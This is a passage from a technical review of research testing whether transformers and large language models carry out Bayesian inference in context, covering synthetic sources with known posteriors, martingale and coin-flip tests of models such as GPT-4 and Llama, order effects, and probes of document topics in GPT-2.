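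The researchers also tried two sets of animal data. In one task, seven mice had to choose the side of a screen on which an image appeared. After more than 1,000 trials, the language model predicted their choices with 86.2% accuracy, compared with the 82.2% that an HMM designed by neuroscientists had reached. In the other task, rats chose between two sides whose chances of reward drifted. A longer context improved the language model's accuracy only marginally, and it remained far behind a specialized model. Old trials become misleading when rewards drift, so the contrast is consistent with the language model learning fixed regularities better than it tracks changes. But the mice had an image to guide them and the rats did not, which could explain much of the difference.

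## Networks trained on sources whose exact posterior is known

Nobody knows the exact process behind a mouse's choices, so nobody can say how well an ideal predictor would have done on them. Ordinary text has the same problem. Researchers avoid it by building the source themselves:

1. Choose a prior p(θ) and a source for each θ, simple enough to allow an exact calculation of the posterior predictive distribution.
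2. Generate training sequences by drawing θ and then the tokens.
3. Train a network to predict the next token, without showing it θ.
4. Compare its probabilities on new sequences with the exact ones.

Ortega and colleagues supplied the theory for this in 2019, and Mikulik and colleagues made the comparison for LSTMs in 2020. Müller and colleagues turned the idea into a practical tool in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022). Their prior-data fitted networks train on datasets simulated from a prior, then make predictions for a new dataset without further training. TabPFN is a later example.

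### What the extra loss measures

As the first section showed, a predictor's expected loss is an irreducible part plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q* is the exact posterior predictive distribution, q is the network's prediction and θ comes from the training prior, then

E[−log q(next | context)] = E[−log q*(next | context)] + E[KL(q* ‖ q)]

The last term is the network's excess loss over the exact predictor. Feder and Urbanke (2026) note in *Learning Source Structure* that one can measure this gap in bits without knowing θ for a particular sequence.

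If the coin with a uniform prior has come up heads 7 times in 10 flips, the exact probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3. A network that outputs the raw frequency, 0.7, has an expected excess loss of 0.0037 bits on that flip. But if the test uses only a coin whose true bias is 0.7, the same network does better than the exact predictor by about 0.0037 bits. The identity holds only when the test sequences come from the training prior, so the gap can be negative on hand-picked sources. The gap is also an average, so it can be tiny even when the network makes large errors in rare contexts, as in Reizinger's example.

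### Three kinds of source

Zhang and colleagues used this approach to test what a network's activations contain. They worked out the predictive sufficient statistic for three kinds of source:

| Source | Main example | What the activations should encode |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable items | numbers from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance | sufficient statistics, such as the mean and variance so far |
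| Hidden Markov model | four states, 64 tokens | posterior over the next hidden state |
| List of hypotheses | points inside one of 784 rectangles | posterior probability of each rectangle |

They trained three-layer transformers whose activation vectors had 128 numbers per position, then fitted linear probes to the vector at the last position read.

For exchangeable data, Zhang's team also used coin flips and exponentially distributed numbers. The probes recovered the sufficient statistics in all three cases. For the normal distribution they also recovered the moments of the posterior, though the higher moments fitted better when the probe had an extra layer. Zhang's team give most weight to the variance, because the training loss on these numbers rewards predicting only the mean. However, predicting the mean does not require the variance, so the result shows that the network kept extra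 information. Mikulik's team found that untrained networks can also do this.

The team then tested the networks on data from a different prior. For coins, the training prior was Beta(2,8) (mean 0.2) and the new prior was Beta(8,2) (mean 0.8). The probes still recovered the statistics, which is good evidence that the networks had learned to summarize the data and not just to recognize familiar sequences. It is little evidence about the networks' prior, because the number of heads in a sequence is the same under any prior. The sequences were also long enough that changing the prior had little effect on the exact prediction. After 400 heads in 500 flips, that prediction is 0.788 under the training prior and 0.800 under the new one.

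A vector of 128 numbers could easily store ten tokens, so the probe might have been computing the statistics from a stored copy. To check, the researchers tried to read the first ten numbers of a sequence from the activations at the tenth. They recovered the tenth number perfectly, but the other nine only roughly, about as well as knowing the distribution would allow. The mean and standard deviation of all ten were easy to recover. This makes a stored copy unlikely, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. A transformer would also gain little from storing one, because attention gives it access to the earlier positions.

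In another HMM control, the probe's accuracy for the belief held before a token fell from 91% to 67% once the network had read that token, while its accuracy for the updated belief rose from 53% to 87%. The activations therefore mostly encode the current belief and retain less information about the previous one.

In the rectangle experiment, accuracy depended on the spacing of the grid lines. The 87% accuracy after 20 points mentioned in the first section was for equal spacing. With alternating wide and narrow spacing, accuracy was 66% after 20 points and 88.5% after 50. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because sometimes no point falls in the strip that separates two candidate rectangles. If the strip makes up a tenth of the larger rectangle, this happens about 12% of the time with 20 points, and even the exact posterior then assigns a higher probability to the smaller rectangle.

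### Many training tasks, but a finite number

The ideal predictor for a finite list of training tasks should be poor at tasks outside the list. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests this with linear regression. Each task is a weight vector w, and each sequence contains pairs (x, y), where y is w·x plus noise. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution, but the network trains on only M different weight vectors.

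The exact predictor for the training distribution averages these M lists:

ŵ = Σ_m w_m exp(−E_m/2σ²) / Σ_m exp(−E_m/2σ²)

Here E_m is the sum of squared errors that task m makes on the pairs so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A predictor that assumes the full normal distribution (with unit variances) uses ridge regression instead:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the inputs so far, one per row. The first formula can only blend weights from training, while ridge regression can learn any weights given enough pairs.

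With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors closely followed the first formula. With many more tasks, it departed from that formula and could solve new tasks. For small transformers, the change came at about 2,900 tasks. Above that number, their learning curves resembled those for an unlimited supply of tasks. Training for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 gave similar curves, so short training does not easily explain the result. Raventós's team called the behavior "non-Bayesian" with respect to the training tasks.

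*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) compared transformers with exact predictors on a wide range of function families. It found evidence that they agree at all prompt lengths, but also found deviations on families outside the training data. A Bayesian predictor that gives a family zero prior probability can never learn it, so a network that learns it must differ from that predictor.

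### A different prior

Ridge regression is exact Bayesian inference under the prior from which the experimenters drew the tasks. A network that follows it has departed from the prior over its training tasks, but may be using this one instead. For example, suppose that training used only two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8. The table compares the exact predictions under this prior with those under a uniform prior.

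| Flips so far | Two-coin prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 | 0.680 | 0.667 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.798 | 0.667 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.800 | 0.696 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.800 | 0.794 |

Long sequences from a training coin hardly distinguish the two priors, because both predictions approach 0.8. Long sequences from a new coin do distinguish them, because the two-coin predictor converges to the bias of the nearest training coin while the other predictor approaches the new coin's true bias. Enough shorter sequences from the training coins also help, because the small differences in loss add up.

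Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on only these two coins and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases. They tested both on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, and the gap between the corresponding exact predictors was 2.290 bits. Both networks had therefore learned their priors accurately.

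Any prior over a coin's bias makes the flips exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. A network that gives heads-tails and tails-heads different probabilities therefore has no such prior. This test requires specifying the possible sources, because if they may be arbitrary sequences, some mixture of them fits any set of predictions.

### Trading loss against complexity

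A network may use the broader prior even when the narrower one gives lower training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, attribute this to the amount of storage the task list requires. They compare a memorizing predictor, whose prior is the list of training tasks, with a generalizing predictor, whose prior is the distribution that produced the list. They trained transformers on urns with balls of several types, on linear regression and on a classification task.

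In all three settings the networks were usually close to one of the two predictors. More training tasks moved them towards the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalized early in training and memorized later. The researchers model the log odds of memorizing over generalizing, after N training steps, as

c N^(1−a) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^b − K_G^b)

ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average training loss minus the memorizing predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, estimated as the compressed size of their code and data. The memorizing predictor must store every task, so K_M grows with the number of tasks. Early in training the complexity term is larger and favors generalization, but the loss term grows with N and can eventually exceed it. If a were 1/2, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time to the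 switch to memorization.

The model's prediction is an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds. With three fitted parameters for checkpoints from 11 training runs, it matched the transformers' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 for regression. Much of this fit comes from having the right pair of predictors, since the networks were nearly always close to one of the two. The model also located the boundary between them, which is a stronger result. Its odds, converted to probabilities, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the networks' measured position between the two predictors.

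Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim by Raventós's team that, with very many tasks, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. In the urn experiments, networks slowly moved towards memorizing even with many tasks. The two results do not directly conflict, because Raventós's team studied regression rather than urns and because, under the model, the switch can take arbitrarily long when the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. Wider networks memorized more, which fits the idea that they are penalized less for complexity.

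Elmoznino and colleagues derive a related preference for simplicity from the prediction loss. This loss is summed over the whole sequence, including early mistakes, so it favors networks that infer simple models from a few items. Their argument is about the complexity of what a network infers from its context, whereas Wurgaft's is about the complexity of the inference method that training puts in the weights.

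Wurgaft's team call their model hierarchical Bayesian, but its weights depend only on training and stay the same throughout a sequence. A Bayesian unsure which of the two priors is right would also update the weights from the sequence. In the coin example, if the weights start equal and 70 of 100 flips are heads, the flips favor the uniform prior by about 3.8 to 1. The full Bayesian prediction is then 0.718, while fixed weights give 0.748. Sequences from new tasks could therefore test this part of the model, but the researchers fitted it only to sequences from training tasks.

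Two predictors may also be too few for sources in which order matters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) considers four, which differ in whether they memorize and in which statistics of the sequence they use. It finds that the simplest memorizing predictor gets worse as the number of tasks grows, while the other three remain fairly stable. With more tasks or longer sequences, estimating the statistics from the sequence itself starts to work better than identifying a known task.

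The prior can also be supplied in the prompt. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) puts 20 example datasets before the one to predict, all from tasks that share a prior. Changing the examples changes the prior without retraining. In linear regression, the network's predictions were very close to those of a hierarchical Bayesian method that knew the correct family of priors. When the prior lay outside the training range and data were scarce, the network predicted better than that method, which is another case where departing from the training prior improves predictions on new tasks.

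### Bayesian wind tunnels

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses the term "Bayesian wind tunnel" for a task with a known posterior and too many hypotheses to memorize. In one such task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings, and training used 100,000. The exact prediction for a new input is uniform over the outputs not yet used. A small transformer's predictions diverged from this distribution by an average of 0.0008 nats.

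In another task, each sequence came from a new HMM with five states, and the average divergence was 0.0001 nats. This conflicts with the reported total variation distance of 0.018, another measure of the difference between two distributions, because Pinsker's inequality requires a larger divergence under either common definition of total variation. The error is small on both measures, but the claimed precision is doubtful.

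These tasks also require less inference about θ than their size suggests. For the matchings, a network can get the exact answer by crossing off used outputs, without representing a posterior over matchings. Each HMM sequence begins with a description of its transition and emission probabilities, so the network has to track the hidden state but not infer those probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim of exact inference to such filtering and elimination. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* is a 2026 follow-up on the kind of inference they exclude.

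They also compared how well architectures recalled which of 16 targets went with a given cue. A transformer scored 100%, Mamba (a network that selectively updates a running memory) scored 97.8%, and an LSTM scored 0.5%, about chance. They conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about a fixed θ but cannot carry forward a belief about a changing state. This conclusion is too general, since LSTMs were the most accurate networks on Xie and colleagues' GINC data, which came from HMMs. GINC has five fixed sets of rules, whereas the wind tunnel gives new rules in every sequence, so the LSTM may have failed to use the description of the rules.

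### Structure shared across a sequence

Feder and Urbanke studied sources in which the network does have to infer hidden structure. In one, each token labels a pair of values, one from a two-state Markov chain and one from an independent eight-state chain. The 16 labels are randomly assigned to pairs for each sequence. A predictor that treats the tokens as a single chain has to estimate 240 free probabilities, while one that discovers the pairs has to estimate only 58.

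After 1,024 tokens, an exact Bayesian predictor that ignores the label pairs has a loss 0.124 bits per token higher than a predictor given the source. The excess loss is only 0.038 bits for one that accounts for the pairs but has to infer which labels form them. Two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, so they gained little or nothing from the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training had an excess loss of about 0.040 bits in both runs. This improvement could come from the extra layers, the extra training, or both.

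The same researchers tested whether transformers also make the exact Bayesian predictor's mistakes. They trained networks on tokens that represent pairs of eight-valued variables under a fixed labeling, then scrambled the 64 labels. The exact predictor, which assumes the original labeling, can never fully adapt, however long the sequence. In one setting, its theoretical long-run extra loss was 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

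Another test covered predictions made right after a token's first appearance. The rest of the sequence helps with this prediction if all tokens in it tend to have the same common successors; otherwise, the best guess is uniform. Transformers trained on sources with shared successors used the rest of the sequence, and their losses were within 0.015 bits of the exact predictor's. A transformer trained on a source without shared successors predicted almost uniformly.

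These tests are better evidence than a matching learning curve. The scrambled labels are especially informative because a network can reach low training loss without failing in the same way as a Bayesian with the training prior. But all these sources drew new parameters for every sequence, so the results cannot show which prior a network would learn from a finite list of tasks that it could memorize.

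### Circuits that could do the inference

The clearest proposal for how a transformer does such inference builds on the earlier point that induction heads could approximate smoothed transition counts, the exact prediction under independent Dirichlet priors. Here smoothing adds a constant α to each count. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how two layers of attention can compute this:

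1. Heads in the first layer copy the preceding tokens to each position, so that the position carries its own recent context.
2. A head in the second layer compares the current context with every earlier one and averages the tokens that followed the matches.
3. The same head gives some attention to a special token at the start of the sequence, which contributes a uniform distribution.

The start token acts as the prior. Suppose there are five possible tokens, α is 1, and the current context has occurred three times, followed twice by A and once by B. The prior adds one count for each possible token, making five of the eight total counts, so the head gives 5/8 of its attention to the start token and 1/8 to each match. The probability of A is then (5/8)(1/5) + 2/8 = 0.375, which is exactly the Bayesian predictive probability, (2 + 1)/(3 + 5).

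Without a start token, the head can spread attention to contexts that match only partly, much as older n-gram models fell back on shorter contexts. Trained transformers showed both patterns and came close to the exact predictor. When contexts with the same last token had similar successors, the networks used partial matches even with a start token, and did better than adding any fixed constant to the counts. D'Angelo and colleagues had no simple exact formula for this case, so the result shows useful smoothing but not exact inference. A hand-built network with only two adjustable numbers matched the trained ones, which is stronger evidence for the proposed circuit than similar outputs alone. However, the sources were very simple, with five tokens and each token depending only on the previous two.

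Agarwal and colleagues base their account on the geometry of the activations. They report that attention represents hypotheses along separate directions and that other activations lie on a curve ordered by the posterior's entropy. In Mamba, the final layer's activations form five clusters, one for each hidden state of the HMM. Like probe results, these patterns do not show that the network uses the information.

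Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention collects the sufficient statistics and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, turn them into a prediction suited to the prior. For hidden pairs, the statistics involve transitions throughout the sequence, so matching the current context is not enough. This could explain why those sources needed deeper networks. However, they present the design as something to test and say that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes the posterior.

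## Tests of Bayesian updating in large language models

Researchers can choose the prior of a small network they train on coin flips, but not the prior of a large language model trained on web text. They also can't calculate the large model's exact posterior, so they test whether it updates by Bayes' rule either by checking properties that hold for every prior or by using data so simple that the prior soon stops mattering.

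### Martingale tests

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked the martingale property: if a Bayesian predictor treats the items as exchangeable, extending the data itself leaves its average prediction unchanged. The researchers showed language models up to 100 items, let them generate more, and repeated this up to 200 times per setting. They used three kinds of data:

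- coin flips with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of a 1
- numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- records of imaginary patients, who had a disease 70% of the time if they had a fever and 30% of the time if they did not.

Each prompt stated that the items were independent and identically distributed. The models were GPT-3 (in two sizes), GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

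The first test statistic, T₁, is the average of the items in the first half of a continuation minus the average in the second half. The second, T₂, measures whether an item is as strongly related to the next item as to one several steps later. Both should be zero apart from sampling noise. With 200 continuations of 100 fair flips, T₁ has a standard deviation of about 0.007 from noise alone, so the test can detect a drift of two or three percentage points. Falck and colleagues set the limits by running the same procedure on an exact Bayesian predictor, and the choice of prior made almost no difference to them.

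After 50 observed flips, most models stayed within the limits for 25 simulated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common with 100 simulated flips. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 flips after seeing 100, their continuations drifted towards 1. On normal data with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 instead simulated numbers with too low a variance, 0.71, when the prompt gave the variance as 1 and uncertainty about the mean can only increase it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on the patient records.

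A third statistic, T₃, measures how uncertainty shrinks with more data. The researchers estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured the range containing the middle half of the estimates. Under Bayesian updating, this range should halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. An unusual prior would not easily explain GPT-3.5's result, because the model was overconfident after a few flips and too uncertain after many. However, T₃ is imprecise because the continuations were half as long as the observed data. Even for an exact Bayesian predictor, about two thirds of the variance in the estimates comes from the randomness of the simulated flips.

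The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They tested models from 2020 to 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The newer studies below used models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are also well behind the best current ones, and examined single predictions instead of repeating the test on long continuations. Newer models would not necessarily do better, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the test (trained further to follow requests), generally did worst. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences improved its results, but it still failed some checks.

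### Coins with a biased start

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, read the probability of "heads" directly from several open models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Before any evidence, every model favored heads. The researchers then added sentences to the prompt such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time". These had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Instruction-tuned models came slightly closer to the stated probability, mainly when it was near 0% or 100%.

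Examples worked better than descriptions. Three coin flips in the prompt improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 did not make them fully accurate. Larger models in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, did not learn more from the examples.

Gupta and colleagues studied the updates using a sequence of 50 flips with a 75% chance of heads followed by 50 with a 25% chance. They fitted a rule that keeps two running counts, α for heads and β for tails, and predicts heads with probability α/(α + β). The rule multiplies both counts by γ before adding each new flip. Setting γ = 1 gives Bayes' rule for a fixed coin, while a smaller γ gives an effective memory of about 1/(1 − γ) flips.

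| Model | γ, base model | Memory in flips | γ, instruction-tuned | Memory in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |

The fitted values suggest that the discount is substantial and that most errors come from faulty updates, although the researchers call the discount slight and attribute most errors to poor priors. The rule discounts the prior along with the old flips, so almost nothing remains of the prior after 100 flips, and any remaining error must come from the update. For a coin with a fixed 75% chance of heads, a γ of 0.88 makes predictions fluctuate indefinitely with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A predictor that updated exactly would typically be off by about 0.04 after 100 flips.

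Some discounting of older flips is reasonable because the coin did change. But a memory of two flips is far too short for a coin that changes once in 100 flips.

The initial preference for heads may not be an error. A language model predicts what people write after "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and writers may choose heads more often than real coins land on it. The study compared the models with real coins and did not count how often each outcome appears in text.

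### "Bayesian in expectation"

A model whose predictions change when the same flips come in a different order cannot be computing an exact posterior for exchangeable data. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this but argue that the important question is how much log loss the order effects cost. Let b be the exact Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction for order g, and q̄ the average of q_g over all orders. They prove that

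average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where J is never negative. J is the cost of using one order instead of averaging the predictions for all of them. Suppose the exact probability of heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.7 for one order and 0.5 for the other. The average is exactly right, but a single order costs about 0.031 bits on average, and all of this is J.

The theorem holds for any predictor, however bad, so the claim that language models are Bayesian in expectation depends on the measurements. After 256 flips, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had an excess loss of 0.020 bits on the next flip, and the 14-billion-parameter version had 0.011 bits. Averaging over different orders of the flips reduced these figures to about 0.002 and 0.001, so order accounted for roughly nine tenths of the excess loss.

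An excess of 0.020 bits is large for this task, because after 256 flips an exact predictor loses only about 0.003 bits from not knowing the coin's bias. The smaller model therefore predicts about as well as an exact predictor that has seen roughly 30 flips. Averaging over orders raises that number to about 140. The measurements support the claim about averages, but people who use a model normally give it their examples in only one order.

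Chlon and colleagues attribute the order effects to positional encodings, which mark each token's position. They trained small transformers on coin flips with four common encodings and with none. Only the networks without an encoding gave the same prediction for every order of the same flips. The researchers had designed the networks to ignore order unless they received an encoding, so this result was inevitable. In an ordinary language model, the causal mask can also make predictions depend on order.

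In a more informative test on the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variation between example orders by a factor of 21. Position information therefore causes most of the order sensitivity in this model, but removing it raised the log loss by 0.020 nats. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, the loss rose much more, from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

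The same study found some evidence that the model uses a summary of the flips. When the researchers replaced a small part of its activations with values from a prompt that had different counts, its prediction moved 88% of the way to the prediction for that other prompt. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. But the researchers replaced activations near the end of the network, so the replacement may have altered a nearly finished prediction instead of the counts behind it.

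The effect of order on the loss also varies between tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats. When a model answered questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging over orders lowered the loss by 0.10 nats per token for Qwen and 0.01 for Llama 3.1.

### Beliefs during a conversation

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models one piece of evidence per turn. In a test with 100 coin flips, the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Giving all the flips in a single prompt noticeably changed the smaller models' predictions, so part of the error came from the conversation format.

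In another test, each simulated user belonged to one of four types with different tastes in films. After each of 50 ratings, the researchers asked which type the user was and how the user would rate another film. The table gives the distance from the exact Bayesian answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the maximum.

| Model | User type | Rating of another film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
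| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at inferring the type but worse at predicting the rating. Under the posterior predictive formula, a better posterior gives a better prediction if the model also knows how each type rates films. The prompts gave only each type's average ratings, so some difference between the predicted and actual rating distributions was unavoidable. Overconfidence may explain why this difference grew with model size. For example, if the average is 3.6 stars, a model that puts nearly all its probability on 4 stars will be far from the actual spread of ratings.

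Samanta and colleagues inferred beliefs from the probabilities of answer letters, and none of the studies in this section asked a model to write down a probability. A model would have learned to write "70%" from texts in which people report probabilities, so the written figure could differ from both its answer-letter probabilities and its next-flip prediction. Finding that stated beliefs are coherent would therefore not show that the token probabilities are coherent, or vice versa.

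### Training a model to update

Models can learn to update better. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time stay fixed, so they serve as θ.

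The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 agreed with an exact Bayesian assistant 84% of the time after training on the assistant's recommendations, and 69% of the time after training on users' actual choices. Before this training, its agreement was near the chance level of 33%. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model.

In principle, training on the user's actual choices and training on the assistant's recommendations should lead to similar recommendations, since log loss on the actual choices rewards the posterior predictive distribution. With limited data, however, the assistant's recommendations are easier to learn from because they follow from the evidence, while a user's choice early in a conversation is partly unpredictable.

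Tsvilodub and colleagues also used linear probes to decode beliefs about the user's preferences. They fed these beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight, which gave 86% agreement for the model trained on the assistant and 78% for the other. So the first model was already using nearly all the information the probes could find, while the second left some of it unused. When the researchers changed the encoded beliefs, the first model's recommendations matched the new beliefs with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 52% for the second. This required changing activations across 32 tokens and eight layers, so the belief is not stored in one place.

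These results show that a transformer can learn to make near-Bayesian choices in a narrow task, but not that pretraining on ordinary text teaches this, since the original model performed almost at chance.

### From a violation to a conclusion

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) treats the martingale violations as evidence of non-Bayesian behavior and concludes that transformers can learn Bayesian prediction but are not inherently Bayesian. The violations rule out a Bayesian predictor that treats the items as exchangeable, but the theory of document variables concerns the ideal predictor of text, and the order of text usually carries information.

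Suppose 99% of lists of 0s and 1s come from coins whose biases are uniformly distributed. The other 1% are sorted, meaning they start with 0 and switch permanently to 1, with a 25% chance of switching at each step. After 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the posterior probability of a sorted list is about 17%, and the probability of another 1 is 0.58. After 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, a sorted list is impossible and the probability of another 1 is 0.50. A perfect Bayesian predictor therefore assigns different probabilities after two lists with the same counts. In its simulated continuations of 0, 0, 0, 1s also become more common on average, because sorted lists eventually switch to 1.

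Falck and colleagues call such drift "introspective hallucination", since the model seems to create knowledge by querying itself. However, the drift is not a contradiction, because a model that generates one token at a time always assigns consistent probabilities to all possible texts. If its average prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.55 over 100 simulated flips, it was already giving the later flips a higher probability of being 1, which is a poor forecast for a coin.

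There are two good replies to this defense. First, the prompts stated that the flips were independent and identically distributed, so a good predictor of text should have put little weight on sorted lists. Second, the proof by Xie and colleagues relies on assumptions that make the examples in a prompt nearly independent given θ, so their version of the theory does predict near-exchangeability. The first reply is weaker if, in training text, people often follow such a statement with flips they invented, alternating between 0 and 1 too regularly. Even an ideal predictor should then expect some dependence on order.

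### Wrong prior, wrong update or sampling drift

The martingale tests and the coin-flip tests detect different errors. The table shows how each error would appear in tests with coins.

| Error | As real flips accumulate | In simulated continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior over the coin's bias | fades | no average drift |
| Forgetting old flips | persists | no average drift, but uncertainty stops shrinking |
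| Exaggerating the evidence | persists | usually drifts, even over short lengths |
| Small errors that feed on the model's own output | stays small | drifts over long lengths |

Forgetting produces no drift because the discounted rule has the martingale property. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rule approaches the earlier rule that moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards each new flip. T₁ and T₂ therefore cannot detect the short memories that Gupta and colleagues found, but T₃ can. Forgetting would also explain why uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, although neither study tested this explanation.

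The coin results of Falck and colleagues mostly fit the last row, since the models passed on short continuations and failed on longer ones. Falck and colleagues anticipated this problem. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. Sampling drift explains the failures on short continuations of normal data less well. Giving a model real flips instead of its own could separate the causes, because sampling drift should disappear but a faulty update rule would still give wrong predictions. The larger models in BayesBench exaggerated the evidence from real flips, so their errors were not sampling drift.

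### What would count against the theory

Any predictions are Bayesian under some choice of sources, so a fair test has to specify sources that plausibly resemble the training text. It should also use models without instruction tuning, because such training can reward confident answers over accurate probabilities. For this reason, the overconfidence of the larger models in BayesBench is weak evidence against the theory.

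A more serious problem for the behavioral claim is that some base models ignored descriptions of biased coins. In ordinary text, a sentence stating that a coin lands on heads 20% of the time should strongly affect what comes next, and order effects cannot explain why a model would ignore it. The base models that ignored these descriptions were small, so the result may only show that they approximate the ideal predictor poorly. If much larger base models also ignored them, the claim would be hard to defend.

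A more direct test uses ordinary documents. If a model extracts the available evidence about θ, combining its predictions with those of a separate topic model or cache should barely reduce the log loss. A large and consistent reduction on new documents from the training distribution would show that the model was failing to use that evidence. This test does not assume that text is exchangeable.

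## Document-level information inside language models

The tests in the last section used only the probabilities that a model outputs. Researchers who want to know whether a pretrained model encodes the topic, language or task of its text have to examine its activations. Their results can support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | What an experimenter has to show | In the sports and finance example |
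|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple probe recovers the variable from the activations | The probe tells sports reports from financial ones |
| Tracked | The recovered probabilities match the posterior as the text goes on | The probe gives sports 0.80 after one "goal" and 0.94 after two |
| Causal | Changing the encoding changes the predictions by the amount the theory specifies | Raising the odds of sports from 1 to 4 lowers the probability of "market" from 0.025 to 0.016 |

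Most results on pretrained models show only that a document-level variable can be decoded from the model's activations. Several experiments also show that changing the encoding has an effect, but they rarely compare the size of that effect with what the theory requires. The model's uncertainty about the variable has been studied least.

### Topic proportions in GPT-2

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues looked for topic proportions, the document variable of LDA. For natural text, the procedure had three steps:

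1. Fit LDA to a collection of documents to obtain each document's topic proportions.
2. Run a language model over each document and average its activations over all the tokens.
3. Train a linear probe to predict the proportions from this average.

The texts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On both datasets, the probe's prediction of a document's main topic matched LDA's more often with trained GPT-2 than with a GPT-2 whose weights were random. The WikiText-103 result is imprecise because its validation set had only 60 documents.

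Nobody knows the true topics of these texts, so the scores measure agreement with LDA, which makes errors of its own. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used synthetic documents generated by LDA, for which they knew the true topic proportions. They compared a probe on a transformer with LDA itself, which is the right model for such data, and with a baseline that used only word embeddings. The probe recovered the topics that had generated the documents.

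### What averaged word vectors already reveal

A skeptic can object that the probe needs no inference by the network. In the earlier example of documents that blend sports and finance, a document with a share θ of sports uses "goal" with probability 0.01 + 0.03θ and "market" with probability 0.04 − 0.03θ. Subtracting one from the other and solving for θ gives

θ = (frequency of "goal" − frequency of "market" + 0.03) / 0.06

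This is a linear function of the word frequencies, so a linear probe could learn it. A network gives each word its own vector at the input, and the average of these vectors over a document is a compressed record of how often each word occurred. Even random vectors preserve some of this record, so a probe could recover some topic information from the untrained GPT-2 too.

Training makes the average more informative, because it gives related words similar vectors. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) proves this for a one-layer transformer and simple documents, where each document draws its words from a few topics and no word belongs to two topics. Like BERT, the network learns to fill in hidden words from the visible ones instead of predicting the next word.

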